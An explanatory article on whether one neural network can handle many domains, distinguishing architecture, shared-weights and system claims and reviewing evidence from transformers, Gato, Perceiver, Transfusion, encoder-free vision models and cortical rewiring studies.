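# Can one neural network handle many domains and tasks? The case for and against general-purpose architectures

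## What counts as one network for many domains

A general-purpose neural network handles several kinds of data or problem, such as text, photographs, speech and robot control, with one design or one trained model. Through most of the 2010s, engineers used convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for text, and joined the two when they needed both. Many current models take in both text and images. People still disagree about whether one network can match a collection of separate ones and whether it should replace them, partly because "one network" has several meanings.

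### Weights, training and the transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) and numbers come out (the probability that the photograph shows a cat). Training sets the weights. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, lay out the standard recipe. It needs examples with known answers and a loss, which is a formula for how far the network's output lies from the right answer, such as the squared difference between the two. Gradient descent then works out how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

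φ_new = φ_old − λ∇R(φ_old)

Here φ stands for all the weights, R for the average loss over the training examples, ∇R for its slope with respect to each weight, and λ for the size of the step. The computer repeats this update many times. Nothing in the procedure is specific to images or words. What the network learns to compute depends on the examples, the loss, and the architecture, which is the arrangement of operations that combine the weights with the input.

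Most general-purpose models use the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (pieces of words, in translation), represents each as a list of numbers, and passes them through a stack of blocks. One part of each block, attention, moves information between tokens. The network multiplies each token's numbers by learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value the first receives. The result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one. Any token can draw on any other in a single step, however far apart they are, but the computation required grows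 with the square of the sequence's length.

The other part of the block, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's numbers by one table of weights, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second table. The weights are the same at every position, so if a sequence mixes words with pieces of a picture, the standard design sends both through the same feed-forward layer. Attention doesn't account for word order on its own, so Vaswani and colleagues added a position signal to each token. Very little else in the design is specific to language.

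### Domains, tasks and built-in assumptions

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, sound or robot actions. A domain is a body of data and problems with its own regularities, such as medical images or Atari games, and one modality can hold many domains. A task is a mapping to learn within a domain, such as captioning an image. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) formally defines a domain as a feature space X with a probability distribution P(X) over it, and a task as a label space Y with a decision function f to be learned from samples. Holiday photographs and chest X-rays of the same size share a feature space, the set of all possible pixel grids, but they fall in very different parts of it, so they are two domains.

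Many functions fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs some basis for preferring one over another. Its inductive bias is the set of assumptions that provide this basis before it sees data. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole picture, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a cat in the left corner is the same kind of object as a cat in the right.

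The transformer assumes much less about images than a convolutional network does, and Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested how this affects accuracy in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut each picture into square patches and fed these as tokens to an almost unmodified transformer, the Vision Transformer. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled pictures, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on 303 million pictures, the largest version scored 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network pre-trained on the same pictures. It also used about a quarter of the computing time, though Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that training details other than the architecture may explain part of that gap. A good assumption can therefore make up for a lack of data, but it helps less as data become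 plentiful. Square patches still build in some of the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports that a transformer can work without this assumption too, taking individual pixels as its tokens.

### Three claims

The claim that one network can handle every domain can mean three things. The architecture claim is that one design suits every domain, though engineers train new weights for each. The weights claim is that a single set of trained weights can handle every domain. The system claim is that one system can handle every domain, possibly with several networks inside it.

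Neural networks of unlimited size can often represent any function, as Duarte and colleagues note, so in a trivial sense almost any architecture suits every domain. The claim worth testing is about learning from finite data on finite hardware. It gains support each time one architecture, retrained for a domain, matches the one specialists developed for that domain, given equal data and computing power. The claim fails if the specialized architecture stays ahead in some domain no matter how much data and computing power both receive. The Vision Transformer trailed at 1.3 million images and led at 303 million, which supports the claim only where data are abundant. That result is of little use to a hospital with a few thousand scans, unless the hospital can start from weights that someone else trained on other images.

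The weights claim has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, one set of weights does passably at everything on a list, and a single working model is enough to confirm it for that list. In the strong form, the shared weights do at least as well as separate networks of the same design, each trained on its own domain. Testing the strong form requires a matched comparison, and there is more than one way to match. Suppose there are two separate networks with a billion weights each. A joint network with one billion weights has half their combined capacity, while one with two billion needs about twice as much compute per token as either separate network. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) compare a joint model with separate models of the same size, keeping the number of training tokens from each modality the same. They call a worse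 joint result competition and a better one synergy. Under this rule, a joint model that only equals two separate models does so with half their combined weights. If the joint model does worse at one size, the strong form could still hold, because a larger joint model might do better than its separate counterparts. Worse results at every feasible size would be strong evidence against it.

The system claim is nearly true by construction, since a menu that opened a different program for each type of file would satisfy it. Failures would show up where one component passes its output to another. For example, if a speech recogniser passes a transcript to a language model, the speaker's tone of voice is lost and no later component can recover it. The informative test is therefore to compare an assembled system with a single network on tasks that need several modalities together.

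The architecture claim and the weights claim are independent. A design might perform best in every domain when retrained for each one, but do badly when one copy is trained on all of them. A shared model might also do well in a domain with little data only because of what it learned in other domains, even though the same design would fail if trained on that domain alone.

### Hard cases

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning program, which means it learns by trial and error from rewards. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran it with one configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and the building game Minecraft. It mostly matched or beat algorithms that other researchers had tuned for each benchmark, though a specialised method, EfficientZero, still scored best on an Atari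 test with very little playing time. DreamerV3 has to be trained from scratch for each new game, so it is strong evidence for the architecture claim but no evidence for the weights claim. The paper leaves training a single model across domains to future work. The architecture claim also needs qualifying, because each agent consists of three networks, one to predict what actions will lead to, one to judge how good the outcomes are, and one to choose the actions. The input layers also differ, with convolutional layers for images and plain ones for lists of measurements. Hafner and colleagues also set the number of training updates per step of experience to suit each benchmark's budget.

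DeepMind's Gato is the opposite case. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one set of about 1.2 billion weights on 604 tasks, and the resulting network could caption images, chat, play Atari and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and an expert program for the task scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the tasks. This confirmed the weak form of the weights claim for a long and varied list of tasks, but it did not support the strong form, because the single-task programs that had produced Gato's Atari data still outperformed it. Gato reached the human average on 23 Atari games, while an agent that Reed and colleagues trained for Atari alone beat human scores on 44. The comparison with the single-task programs was not matched, however, since they learned by playing and Gato learned by imitating recordings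 of them.

A mixture of experts is harder to classify. It replaces a layer with many sub-networks, and a learned router activates only a few of them for each token. Engineers train the whole model on a single loss, so by the ordinary definition it has one set of weights. But if picture tokens always went to one group of experts and words to another, that layer would amount to two specialist networks. The architecture alone doesn't show whether this happens, so one has to check how far different domains use the same experts in the trained model.

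A language model and an attached image encoder are, when first joined, a system of several networks. *Generalist Multimodal AI* (Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual parts: an encoder for each modality, typically trained separately; a projection that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use; the language model itself; and often a separate decoder to produce images or sound. With further training on pictures and text together, the language model's weights become shared between the two, while the encoder still processes only images.

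The terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" can describe either when image data enters training or how a model is built. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use them for timing. Late fusion adds image data after a period of text-only training, and early fusion mixes the two from the first step. With a fixed amount of data, early fusion better preserved performance on text, while late fusion gave better predictions on image data, an advantage that shrank as the models grew. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) uses the terms for architectures, all trained from scratch. Late-fusion models have a separate image encoder and early-fusion models do not. The two kinds reached similar loss with the same computing power, but the early-fusion models needed fewer parameters. Only this second comparison bears on whether a separate encoder is worth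 having, because both variants in the first used a pre-trained one.

A service that routes requests between models supports only the system claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that chooses between them, and a plan to merge these abilities into a single model "in the near future". More than a year later, the company still offered several models. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) presents a suite of models for different kinds of work, and Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that agents called Dots choose a model for each task and can use more than one. This does not mean that shared weights have failed. GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the models Sood names, is faster and lets OpenAI serve more users, so OpenAI would have reason to keep several generalists of different cost even if the largest were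 best at everything.

The last case is a model that calls specialist tools. A language model that sends chess positions to a chess engine and reports the replies will play superb chess, but the chess skill lies outside its weights, so its score measures the whole system. A fair test of the model itself would measure how well it recognises when to call the engine, puts the question and uses the answer.

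### Where one modality ends and another begins

"Many domains" is as loose a term as "one network". In *What is Multimodality?*, Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) examined the usual definitions of a modality and found counterexamples to each. If modalities correspond to human senses, a text file and a screenshot of it are the same modality because people read both by eye, even though a program must process them quite differently to extract the text. If modalities correspond to encodings, the same photograph saved as PNG and as JPEG becomes two modalities. The encoding definition also had more support when images and text needed different kinds of network, but much of that support is gone now that transformers can process both. Parcalabescu and colleagues propose defining modality relative to a task. Two inputs belong to different modalities if they reach the learner in different representations,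 or if no one-to-one mapping connects the units of information they carry for that task. On this view, a transcript may replace a recording when the task is to find the topic, but not when it is to judge the speaker's mood.

Aghajanyan and colleagues define distinct modalities by an experimental test based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sequence. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The test compares the mean perplexity of a model trained on dataset A when it predicts A and when it predicts dataset B. If its perplexity on B is more than σ times its perplexity on A, the two datasets are distinct modalities. With σ = 3, they settled on seven modalities: text, images, images with text, speech, speech with text, computer code, and molecules written as strings of symbols.

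Whether a dataset counts as a separate modality or as a domain within one depends on the threshold, σ. Suppose that a text model has a perplexity of 12 on prose and 40 on code. Code is a separate modality if σ = 3, which puts the cut-off at 36, but a domain within text if σ = 4, which puts it at 48. The result can also depend on which dataset the model was trained on, since a model of A may predict B better than a model of B predicts A. The measure is most informative where datasets share tokens, as prose and code do. Aghajanyan and colleagues gave pictures their own tokens, which would be absent from the training data of a text-only model, so such a model would fail on any picture, regardless of its content. Distance between datasets is therefore a matter of degree, and the number of modalities a model covers is a poor measure of how general it is. A network that covers prose, code and molecules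 may span a wider range of data than a network that covers photographs and their captions.

Two questions remain. Can one set of weights learn many very different domains? If it can, is it better than a separate network for each domain, trained with the same data and computing power, or a system that combines specialists?

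## How one network takes in and produces text, images, sound and actions

The body of a transformer works on a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers of one fixed length, and does the same arithmetic wherever the numbers came from. Raw text is a string of symbols, a photograph is a grid of brightness values, a second of sound is tens of thousands of pressure readings, and a robot arm needs continuous commands for its motors. A single network that handles all of these has to convert each kind of data into vectors and convert the results back. Designs differ mainly in how much of the system they reserve for each kind of data.

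### Small networks around a shared body

One early approach gave each modality its own small converter and shared the rest of the network, the body, across all tasks. *One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) describes such a network, called MultiModel, trained jointly on eight tasks: image classification, image captioning, speech recognition, English parsing and four directions of translation. Its converters, called modality nets, handle text, images, audio and categories. The text net looks up a learned vector for each subword in a vocabulary of about 8,000. The image net is a stack of convolutions that gradually shrinks the picture while describing each remaining location in more detail. The audio net applies eight similar blocks to a waveform or to a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. The category net turns the body's output into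 a score for each class. Tasks that involve the same modality share a net, so all four translation directions use one text net and one vocabulary.

In the body, an encoder processes the input, a mixer combines it with what the network has produced so far, and a decoder generates the next piece. These parts contain convolutions, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. The task isn't always clear from the input, since a user might want an English sentence translated into German or turned into a parse tree. Kaiser and colleagues therefore start the decoder with a command token, such as To-English or To-Parse-Tree, each with its own learned vector.

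They also retrained the network without some of its parts to see which tasks needed them. Without attention, the share of subwords it predicted correctly in English-French translation fell from 76% to 72%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 67%. Without the mixture-of-experts layers, translation fell to 74% and ImageNet to 66%. Both parts came from research on language, but neither made image recognition worse.

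This is modest support for the architecture claim. The test covered only two tasks and left the convolutions in place, so it doesn't show whether a body without them could handle images. It also probably used copies trained separately on each task, and so has little bearing on shared weights, because the 67% baseline equals the accuracy of a MultiModel trained on ImageNet alone, while the jointly trained one reached 66%. MultiModel was also well short of the specialised systems of its day. Its top five guesses included the right answer for 86% of ImageNet pictures, against 95% for the best system, though Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning.

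### One flat sequence of tokens

Gato, which followed five years later, has much simpler converters. Reed and colleagues turn all data into one flat sequence, a step called tokenisation, and train a standard transformer to continue it. Text becomes subwords numbered from 0 to 31,999. Button presses and other discrete values become integers from 0 to 1,023. These numbers overlap with the ones for text, so the network has to use context to tell a button press from a subword. Continuous values, such as joint angles, go into 1,024 bins numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. Images become patches of 16×16 pixels, in reading order from the top left.

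Suppose a robot receives the instruction "stack the red block" and a 224×224 camera image, and the demonstration it learns from responds with a torque of 0.3 on one joint. Suppose also that each word is a single subword. The image has 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which Reed and colleagues rescale to lie between −1 and 1 and then divide by 4. All of Gato's environments define actions between −1 and 1, and the bins divide that range equally. Counting from zero, the torque falls in bin

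⌊(0.3 + 1)/2 × 1024⌋ = ⌊665.6⌋ = 665,

and adding 32,000 gives token 32,665. A separator marks the boundary between what the robot observes and what it does, so the whole time step takes up 202 positions:

| Position | Content | Form | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | "stack the red block" | four integers below 32,000 | yes |
| 5–200 | camera image | 196 patches of 768 values | no |
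| 201 | separator | reserved marker | no |
| 202 | torque of 0.3 | the integer 32,665 | yes |

To control the robot, the software reverses the last conversion. Bin 665 covers torques from about 0.2988 to 0.3008, so the rounding error is below 0.002.

Measurements such as joint velocities can lie far outside the range from −1 to 1, so Gato first squashes them with the function

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(100 · 256 + 1),

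where sgn(x) is the sign of x. A velocity of 5 gives F = 6.217/10.150 = 0.612, which falls in bin 825 and becomes token 32,825. The function maps everything between −256 and 256 into the allowed range and keeps most of the precision for small values. If 1,024 equal bins covered −256 to 256 directly, each would be half a unit wide, and readings of 0.05 and 0.4 would be indistinguishable. After squashing, they land in bins 602 and 699. For large readings, a bin spans about 2% of the value.

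A lookup table then turns each integer into a vector of 2,048 numbers. A patch has no integer, so a small convolutional block turns its 768 values into a vector of the same length, and learned markers for row and column record where the patch lay in the picture. The training loss for a batch of sequences is

L(θ) = −Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1}),

where θ stands for the weights, b for a sequence in the batch, l for a position in it, and s_l for the token there. The mask m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. In the example only 5 of the 202 positions count. The image helps to predict the torque, but the network never learns to predict the image, which is why Gato can caption pictures and can't draw them.

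Gato has no command tokens, so Reed and colleagues use demonstrations to indicate the task. They began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode of the same task, and at test time they show the network a successful demonstration. The demonstration shares the context window with everything else. Gato trained on windows of 1,024 tokens, which hold five time steps like the one above. The robot arm acted 20 times a second, so at this image size the window would cover a quarter of a second.

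### Raw input through a fixed set of vectors

Patches keep the sequence short, but they suit only data that lie on a grid. Feeding in single pixels would avoid this restriction but would take far more computation. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, and ordinary attention compares each pixel with every other, which takes about 2.5 billion match scores per layer.

*Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) avoided most of this computation by using a fixed set of learned vectors, called latents, with 512 for ImageNet. The latents supply the queries and the pixels supply the keys and values, so reading the image once takes 50,176 × 512, or about 26 million, match scores. The latents then attend to one another, which takes 512 × 512, or about 262,000, scores per layer, regardless of input size. The best ImageNet version read the pixels eight times, with six layers of processing among the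 latents after each reading. It needed roughly 218 million scores in total, against 121 billion for a 48-layer transformer that worked on the pixels directly. Kaiser and colleagues had rejected a fixed-size representation because it would be a bottleneck, and reading the pixels repeatedly is a way to reduce this problem.

Attention ignores order, so each pixel carries a tag made of sines and cosines of its coordinates. Images need two coordinates, sound one and video three. With these tags, the Perceiver classified 78.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 77.6% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 77.9% for a Vision Transformer. Jaegle and colleagues then shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way after attaching the tags. The Perceiver still scored 78.0%, because its design never uses pixel order. When retrained with the same tags, ResNet-50 fell from 73.5% to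 39.4% after the shuffle, and the Vision Transformer fell from 76.7% to 61.7%. These drops show how much the two networks rely on neighbouring pixels being next to each other in the input.

The Perceiver also worked on sound in nearly raw form. Jaegle and colleagues cut each 1.28-second clip, which contains 61,440 samples, into 480 segments of 128. On AudioSet, a collection of video clips with labels for the sounds in them, the Perceiver scored 38.3 out of 100 from the raw waveform and 38.4 from a spectrogram, the form to which audio engineers normally convert sound first.

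The first Perceiver could only output a category. *Perceiver IO*, by Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), adds a query for every element of the output. To predict how one pixel moves between two video frames, for example, the network forms a query from that pixel's position and content, and the query attends to the latents to produce the prediction. The network can output a sentence, a video or a set of game units just by using different queries. On GLUE, a group of language tests, Perceiver IO scored 81.0 when it read text as raw bytes instead of subwords. BERT, a standard transformer, scored 81.1 with subwords. With bytes it scored only 71.5, because byte sequences are longer and the model had to be much smaller to use a similar amount of computation.

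One version of Perceiver IO compressed video, sound and a class label into the same latents, where they had to share the available space, and then reconstructed all three. When training emphasized picture and sound quality, the network recovered the hidden label about 10% of the time. Giving the label more weight raised this to 45% but made the video less accurate. Although the architecture accepted all three modalities, a person still had to decide how much weight to give each.

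### Producing images alongside text

A language model learns by assigning a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary, and images have no vocabulary. Chameleon, a model from 2024, gives them one. An autoencoder, which is a pair of networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, first turns the picture into a grid of vectors. A quantisation step replaces each vector with an entry from a learned codebook, and the entry's number becomes a token. The transformer can then treat pictures and prose alike, with one loss:

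L_LM = E[−log P_θ(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1})],

where y_i is the next subword or image code and E denotes the average over the training data. This is about as uniform as a design can be, but rounding to the codebook throws away detail.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, kept the vectors continuous and used a second loss for them. Their method, diffusion, trains a network to remove noise. It mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε,

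x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t shrinks from near 1 to near 0 as the step t increases, so that the image gradually disappears. The network receives the mixture, the step and the context c, such as a caption, and predicts the noise:

L_DDPM = E[‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²].

One transformer learns both tasks by minimizing the total loss L_LM + λL_DDPM, where λ sets the weight of the image part. Each text token can attend only to earlier tokens, as usual in language models, while patches of the same image can attend to one another. When the network produces the marker that opens an image, the program stops sampling tokens, appends patches of pure noise and has the network remove the noise over many steps before it returns to sampling text.

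Zhou and colleagues compared Transfusion with the Chameleon recipe using the same data and compute, and autoencoders that differed only in the quantisation step. Transfusion matched Chameleon's image quality with less than a third of the compute, and its caption quality with 21.8%. Surprisingly, it also needed only 50–60% of the compute to predict text equally well, although the image codes affect text only indirectly. The Chameleon recipe includes extra normalisation and a lower learning rate to keep training stable, so the codes may not account for the whole gap.

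Many newer models replace diffusion with a close relative, flow matching. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, mix noise and image along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t)ε + tz₀, and train the network to predict the direction from one to the other:

L_flow = E[‖v_θ(z_t, t) − (z₀ − ε)‖²].

This loss has three times the weight of the text loss. The model also handles actions differently from Gato. It receives a robot's movements as ordinary text, with distances and angles written as numerals, so it needs no bins or new vocabulary. It then predicts what the camera will see next.

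### Why separate image encoders persist

Transfusion's transformer holds most of the model's weights, but its standard version works on images that a separate, pretrained autoencoder has compressed. Most models that only need to understand images also have a separate encoder. The simplest reason is that good encoders already exist. SigLIP 2, a popular one, learned from 40 billion pairs of images and text, and a team can download it instead of repeating that training. But an encoder adds weights that only images use, and those weights process the image before the model combines it with text.

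In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested these three ingredients separately. They trained every model from scratch on the same data and with the same total compute, including any used to train the encoder beforehand. The table gives results for a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Every variant except the plain encoder-free model adds 0.4 billion.

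| Where the extra weights go | Questions about images | Of these, reading text and charts | Text tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder, trained from scratch | 44.4% | 38.2% | 49.7% |
| No extra weights (encoder-free) | 39.0% | 25.2% | 50.7% |
| Wider layers, shared by images and text | 38.6% | 29.3% | 51.3% |
| First eight layers, images only | 45.0% | 36.0% | 50.4% |
| Last eight layers, images only | 35.1% | 23.3% | 49.8% |
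| First eight layers, extra branch for all tokens | 42.3% | 30.8% | 51.2% |

Reserving weights for images near the start of processing helped. Placing these weights inside the first eight layers of the language model worked as well as putting the same number in a separate image encoder. Pretraining the encoder made no difference when it used up to 15% of the compute budget, and did harm at 60%. It did not help even when Brown and colleagues excluded the compute it used from the budget. Longer pretraining made the encoder better at classifying ImageNet pictures but did not improve the answers to questions about images.

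Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, expect the encoder's advantage to disappear with scale. They trained language models of eleven sizes with and without a pretrained encoder. On text the two versions were almost equal. On data with images the encoder-free version did worse at every scale they measured, and at the largest budget it needed about 1.6 times the compute to reach the same loss. But its loss fell faster as compute increased, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. They estimate that the encoder-free version would catch up first on diagrams and other material that depends mostly on language, and much later on captions and text inside images.

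The crossing is an extrapolation, and Brown and colleagues trained models well past that budget, up to 2.9 × 10²² operations, without seeing the gap close. Two differences between the studies could explain this. Brown and colleagues gave small models far more data than is optimal for the compute, and Chen and colleagues predict a later crossing in that case. Chen and colleagues also used mixture-of-experts models, in which some experts may have taken over the encoder's role, while Brown and colleagues did not. Encoder size is a less likely explanation. Both studies kept it fixed in these runs, and when Brown and colleagues increased it along with the language model in a separate series, the encoder-free version needed about three times the compute at every size.

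*Tuna-2* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with 7 billion weights, both trained to understand and generate images. One had a SigLIP 2 encoder, and the other, also called Tuna-2, took in raw pixel patches directly. The model with the encoder did better early in training, but by the end Tuna-2 did better on nine of twelve tests of understanding and tied on one. Tuna-2 was slightly worse at editing images and, on one of two benchmarks, at generating them.

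A possible reason is that Tuna-2 had to predict images as well as text. In the other two studies the loss covered only text, so the model could learn to represent image patches only through text tokens that attended to them. Chen and colleagues saw the effect of this in their encoder-free models. The loss fell slowly for a long time, then dropped sharply just as attention to image tokens in one middle layer rose from 0.22 to 0.65. A loss on the pixels gives the model a direct training signal for image patches from the start. However, none of these experiments isolates that factor. Tong and colleagues also trained on image generation, and still found that raw pixels did somewhat worse than SigLIP 2 on questions about images.

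Developers have not settled on one approach either. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 4 among recent encoder-free models, and *PixelUMM* (2026) extends raw-pixel input to video by cutting the video into small blocks of space and time. Brown and colleagues note that Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model without an encoder but gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, one with 292 million weights.

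### How far one architecture suits every kind of data

The encoder in Brown and colleagues' experiments is a 27-layer transformer, so its advantage doesn't count against the claim that one architecture can handle many domains. It suggests that images and text do better when they don't share all their weights in the earliest layers. In 2017, MultiModel used convolutions to take in images and sound. By 2026, the same kind of block could process both images and text, and the architecture differed between them only in how data entered and left the network.

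The case for general-purpose networks is weaker where specialists have built knowledge of a domain into their methods. On ModelNet40, a set of 3D shapes described by points in space, Jaegle and colleagues found that the Perceiver scored 85.7%, higher than the other general designs they tried. PointNet++, a network designed for such data, reached 91.9% with the help of extra geometric features. ModelNet40 has only 9,843 training examples, so the gap fits the pattern of the Vision Transformer, where built-in assumptions mattered most when data were scarce. But even on AudioSet, which has 1.7 million training clips, a system with separate networks for sound and video scored 46.2, against 44.2 for a tuned Perceiver that took in both together.

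Jaegle and colleagues' Perceiver IO had mixed results on optical flow, the task of tracking how each pixel moves between frames. Researchers had developed some of the most elaborate architectures in computer vision for this task. With little tuning, Perceiver IO had an average error of 2.42 pixels on the harder version of the Sintel benchmark, against 2.57 for RAFT, a leading specialised network. On KITTI, which uses real driving scenes, RAFT had the smaller error, 4.23 against 4.98.

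Researchers still adjust a design for each domain, even when it works in all of them. For AudioSet, Jaegle and colleagues blanked out the video in 30% of training examples, which raised the combined score by more than three points. They also chose different ways to distort the training data for images, sound and shapes. The largest adjustment may be the position tags, which encode the flat layout of an image and which pixels are neighbours. When the Perceiver had to learn its own tags, ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.0% to 70.9%. Part of that drop may have another cause, because training became unstable and the network could read the image only once instead of eight times. Still, with 1.3 million labelled pictures, the network reached most of its earlier accuracy without being given the layout of an image. For a modality whose layout nobody knows how to describe, such as smell, learned tags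 may be the only option.

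## The argument for a single general model

A design that accepts almost every kind of data does not by itself justify putting everything into one trained model. Schmidhuber's *One Big Net For Everything* (2018) is an early argument for doing so. It describes a single recurrent network, ONE, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. ONE keeps learning new skills without losing old ones, and an extra input specifies which goal it should pursue. A copy of ONE learns each new skill by trial and error and may forget other skills in the process. The system stores traces, which are complete records of inputs, goals, actions and rewards. Gradient descent then trains ONE to reproduce the copy's new behaviour and every old behaviour still worth keeping. This second stage needs no further interaction with the environment, which is usually the most resource-intensive part of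 learning.

Schmidhuber expected that fitting many skills into a network of limited capacity would force it to use common parts for similar skills, and that those parts would make later, related skills quicker to learn. Gato's training resembled the second stage of his proposal, since it imitated recordings of single-task programs, but it played Atari less well than the programs it copied. Limited capacity could also make skills displace one another, so the approach works only if the skills have enough in common.

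The broader argument has four premises. They support different claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest.

### 1. Brains suggest that one learning procedure suits many senses

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that local circuits throughout the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, process their input in a similar way. He wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*. On this view, an area is visual largely because it receives signals from the eyes. Mountcastle proposed that the repeating unit was the column, a vertical group of neurons with similar responses. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, calls the column's status as a basic unit controversial and cites a review by Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams, who concluded that it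 "may have no function". Mountcastle wrote only of similar processing, and the popular claim that the whole cortex runs one algorithm is Jeff Hawkins's reading of him.

A more direct test is to send one sense's signals to another sense's cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports such a test in ferrets. Surgery at birth cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex, and nerve fibres from the eye grew into it instead. The researchers later showed the animals striped patterns at different angles and measured the responses of primary auditory cortex. In two normal ferrets, imaging found no response there. In the rewired ferrets, cells preferred particular angles about as sharply as cells in normal visual cortex do.

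These cells were arranged in a less orderly way than those in normal visual cortex, where cells with different preferred angles surround certain points like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues counted 4.5 such points per square millimetre in normal visual cortex and 1.1 in rewired auditory cortex. The rewiring also changed connections within the cortex. A tracer injected at one spot revealed about 12 clusters of connected cells in rewired cortex, the same number as in visual cortex, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex. The clusters were less regularly spaced than in visual cortex.

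Rewired ferrets could also use their rewired auditory cortex to see. After experimenters destroyed the normal visual pathway, the ferrets still responded to lights as lights and not as sounds. They lost this ability when experimenters also destroyed the rewired cortex. With that cortex intact, they could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though with lower acuity than through the normal pathway.

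People can learn a milder version of this without surgery. *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969) introduced a system that converted a television camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on the user's back. In *'Visual' Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012) trained nine blind adults, eight of them blind from birth, on a later device that converts images to sound. It scans each image from side to side, turning height into pitch and brightness into loudness. After an average of 73 hours of training, the participants listened to images of the letter E and reported which of four ways it pointed. Their acuity ranged from 20/200 to 20/600, where 20/200 means recognising at 20 feet what a normal eye recognises at 200. Five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's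 threshold for blindness. An earlier test with touch had reached 20/860. But each answer took about nine seconds, and a trainer had taught the participants how to interpret the sounds. The experiment shows that a brain can extract shapes from sound, but gives little evidence about which parts of the brain learned to do it.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reject the idea that a cortical area can take on any function, even early in life. To show that an area has taken on a new function, they require a new input, a new computation, and evidence that both matter to behaviour. They argue that the experiment that routed visual input to ferrets' auditory cortex doesn't meet the last requirement, because detecting a light doesn't require cells that respond best to lines at particular angles. They also point out that auditory and visual cortex already have similar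 basic circuits, and that nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in prefrontal cortex, which lacks those circuits. If young cortex could learn anything, healthy areas should take over from those damaged by a stroke around the time of birth, yet most children who have had such strokes have lifelong disabilities. Some do recover normal language using the right hemisphere, but the same regions already take part in language in healthy people.

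This objection is compatible with a narrower premise. Makin and Krakauer themselves explain the ferret results by proposing that primary sensory areas perform a generic computation on whatever input arrives. That is nearly what the argument needs for sight and hearing, but it doesn't support extending the idea to planning or language. The disorderly map and lower acuity are also consistent with each cortical area being somewhat suited to its usual input from the start.

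Even if accepted in full, the brain evidence supports only the architecture claim. Visual and auditory cortex are separate tissue with separate connections. The ferrets' auditory cortex learned to process visual input after losing its usual input, much as an engineer retrains one design on new data. No patch of cortex had to do both jobs with the same connections. A brain divided into areas with stable roles is at least as good a model for a system of specialists as for one undivided network. The Perceiver's results on images, sound and text are more direct evidence for the architecture claim because they come from an artificial neural network.

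### 2. General methods that use more computation overtake hand-built ones

The second premise comes from the history of AI. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

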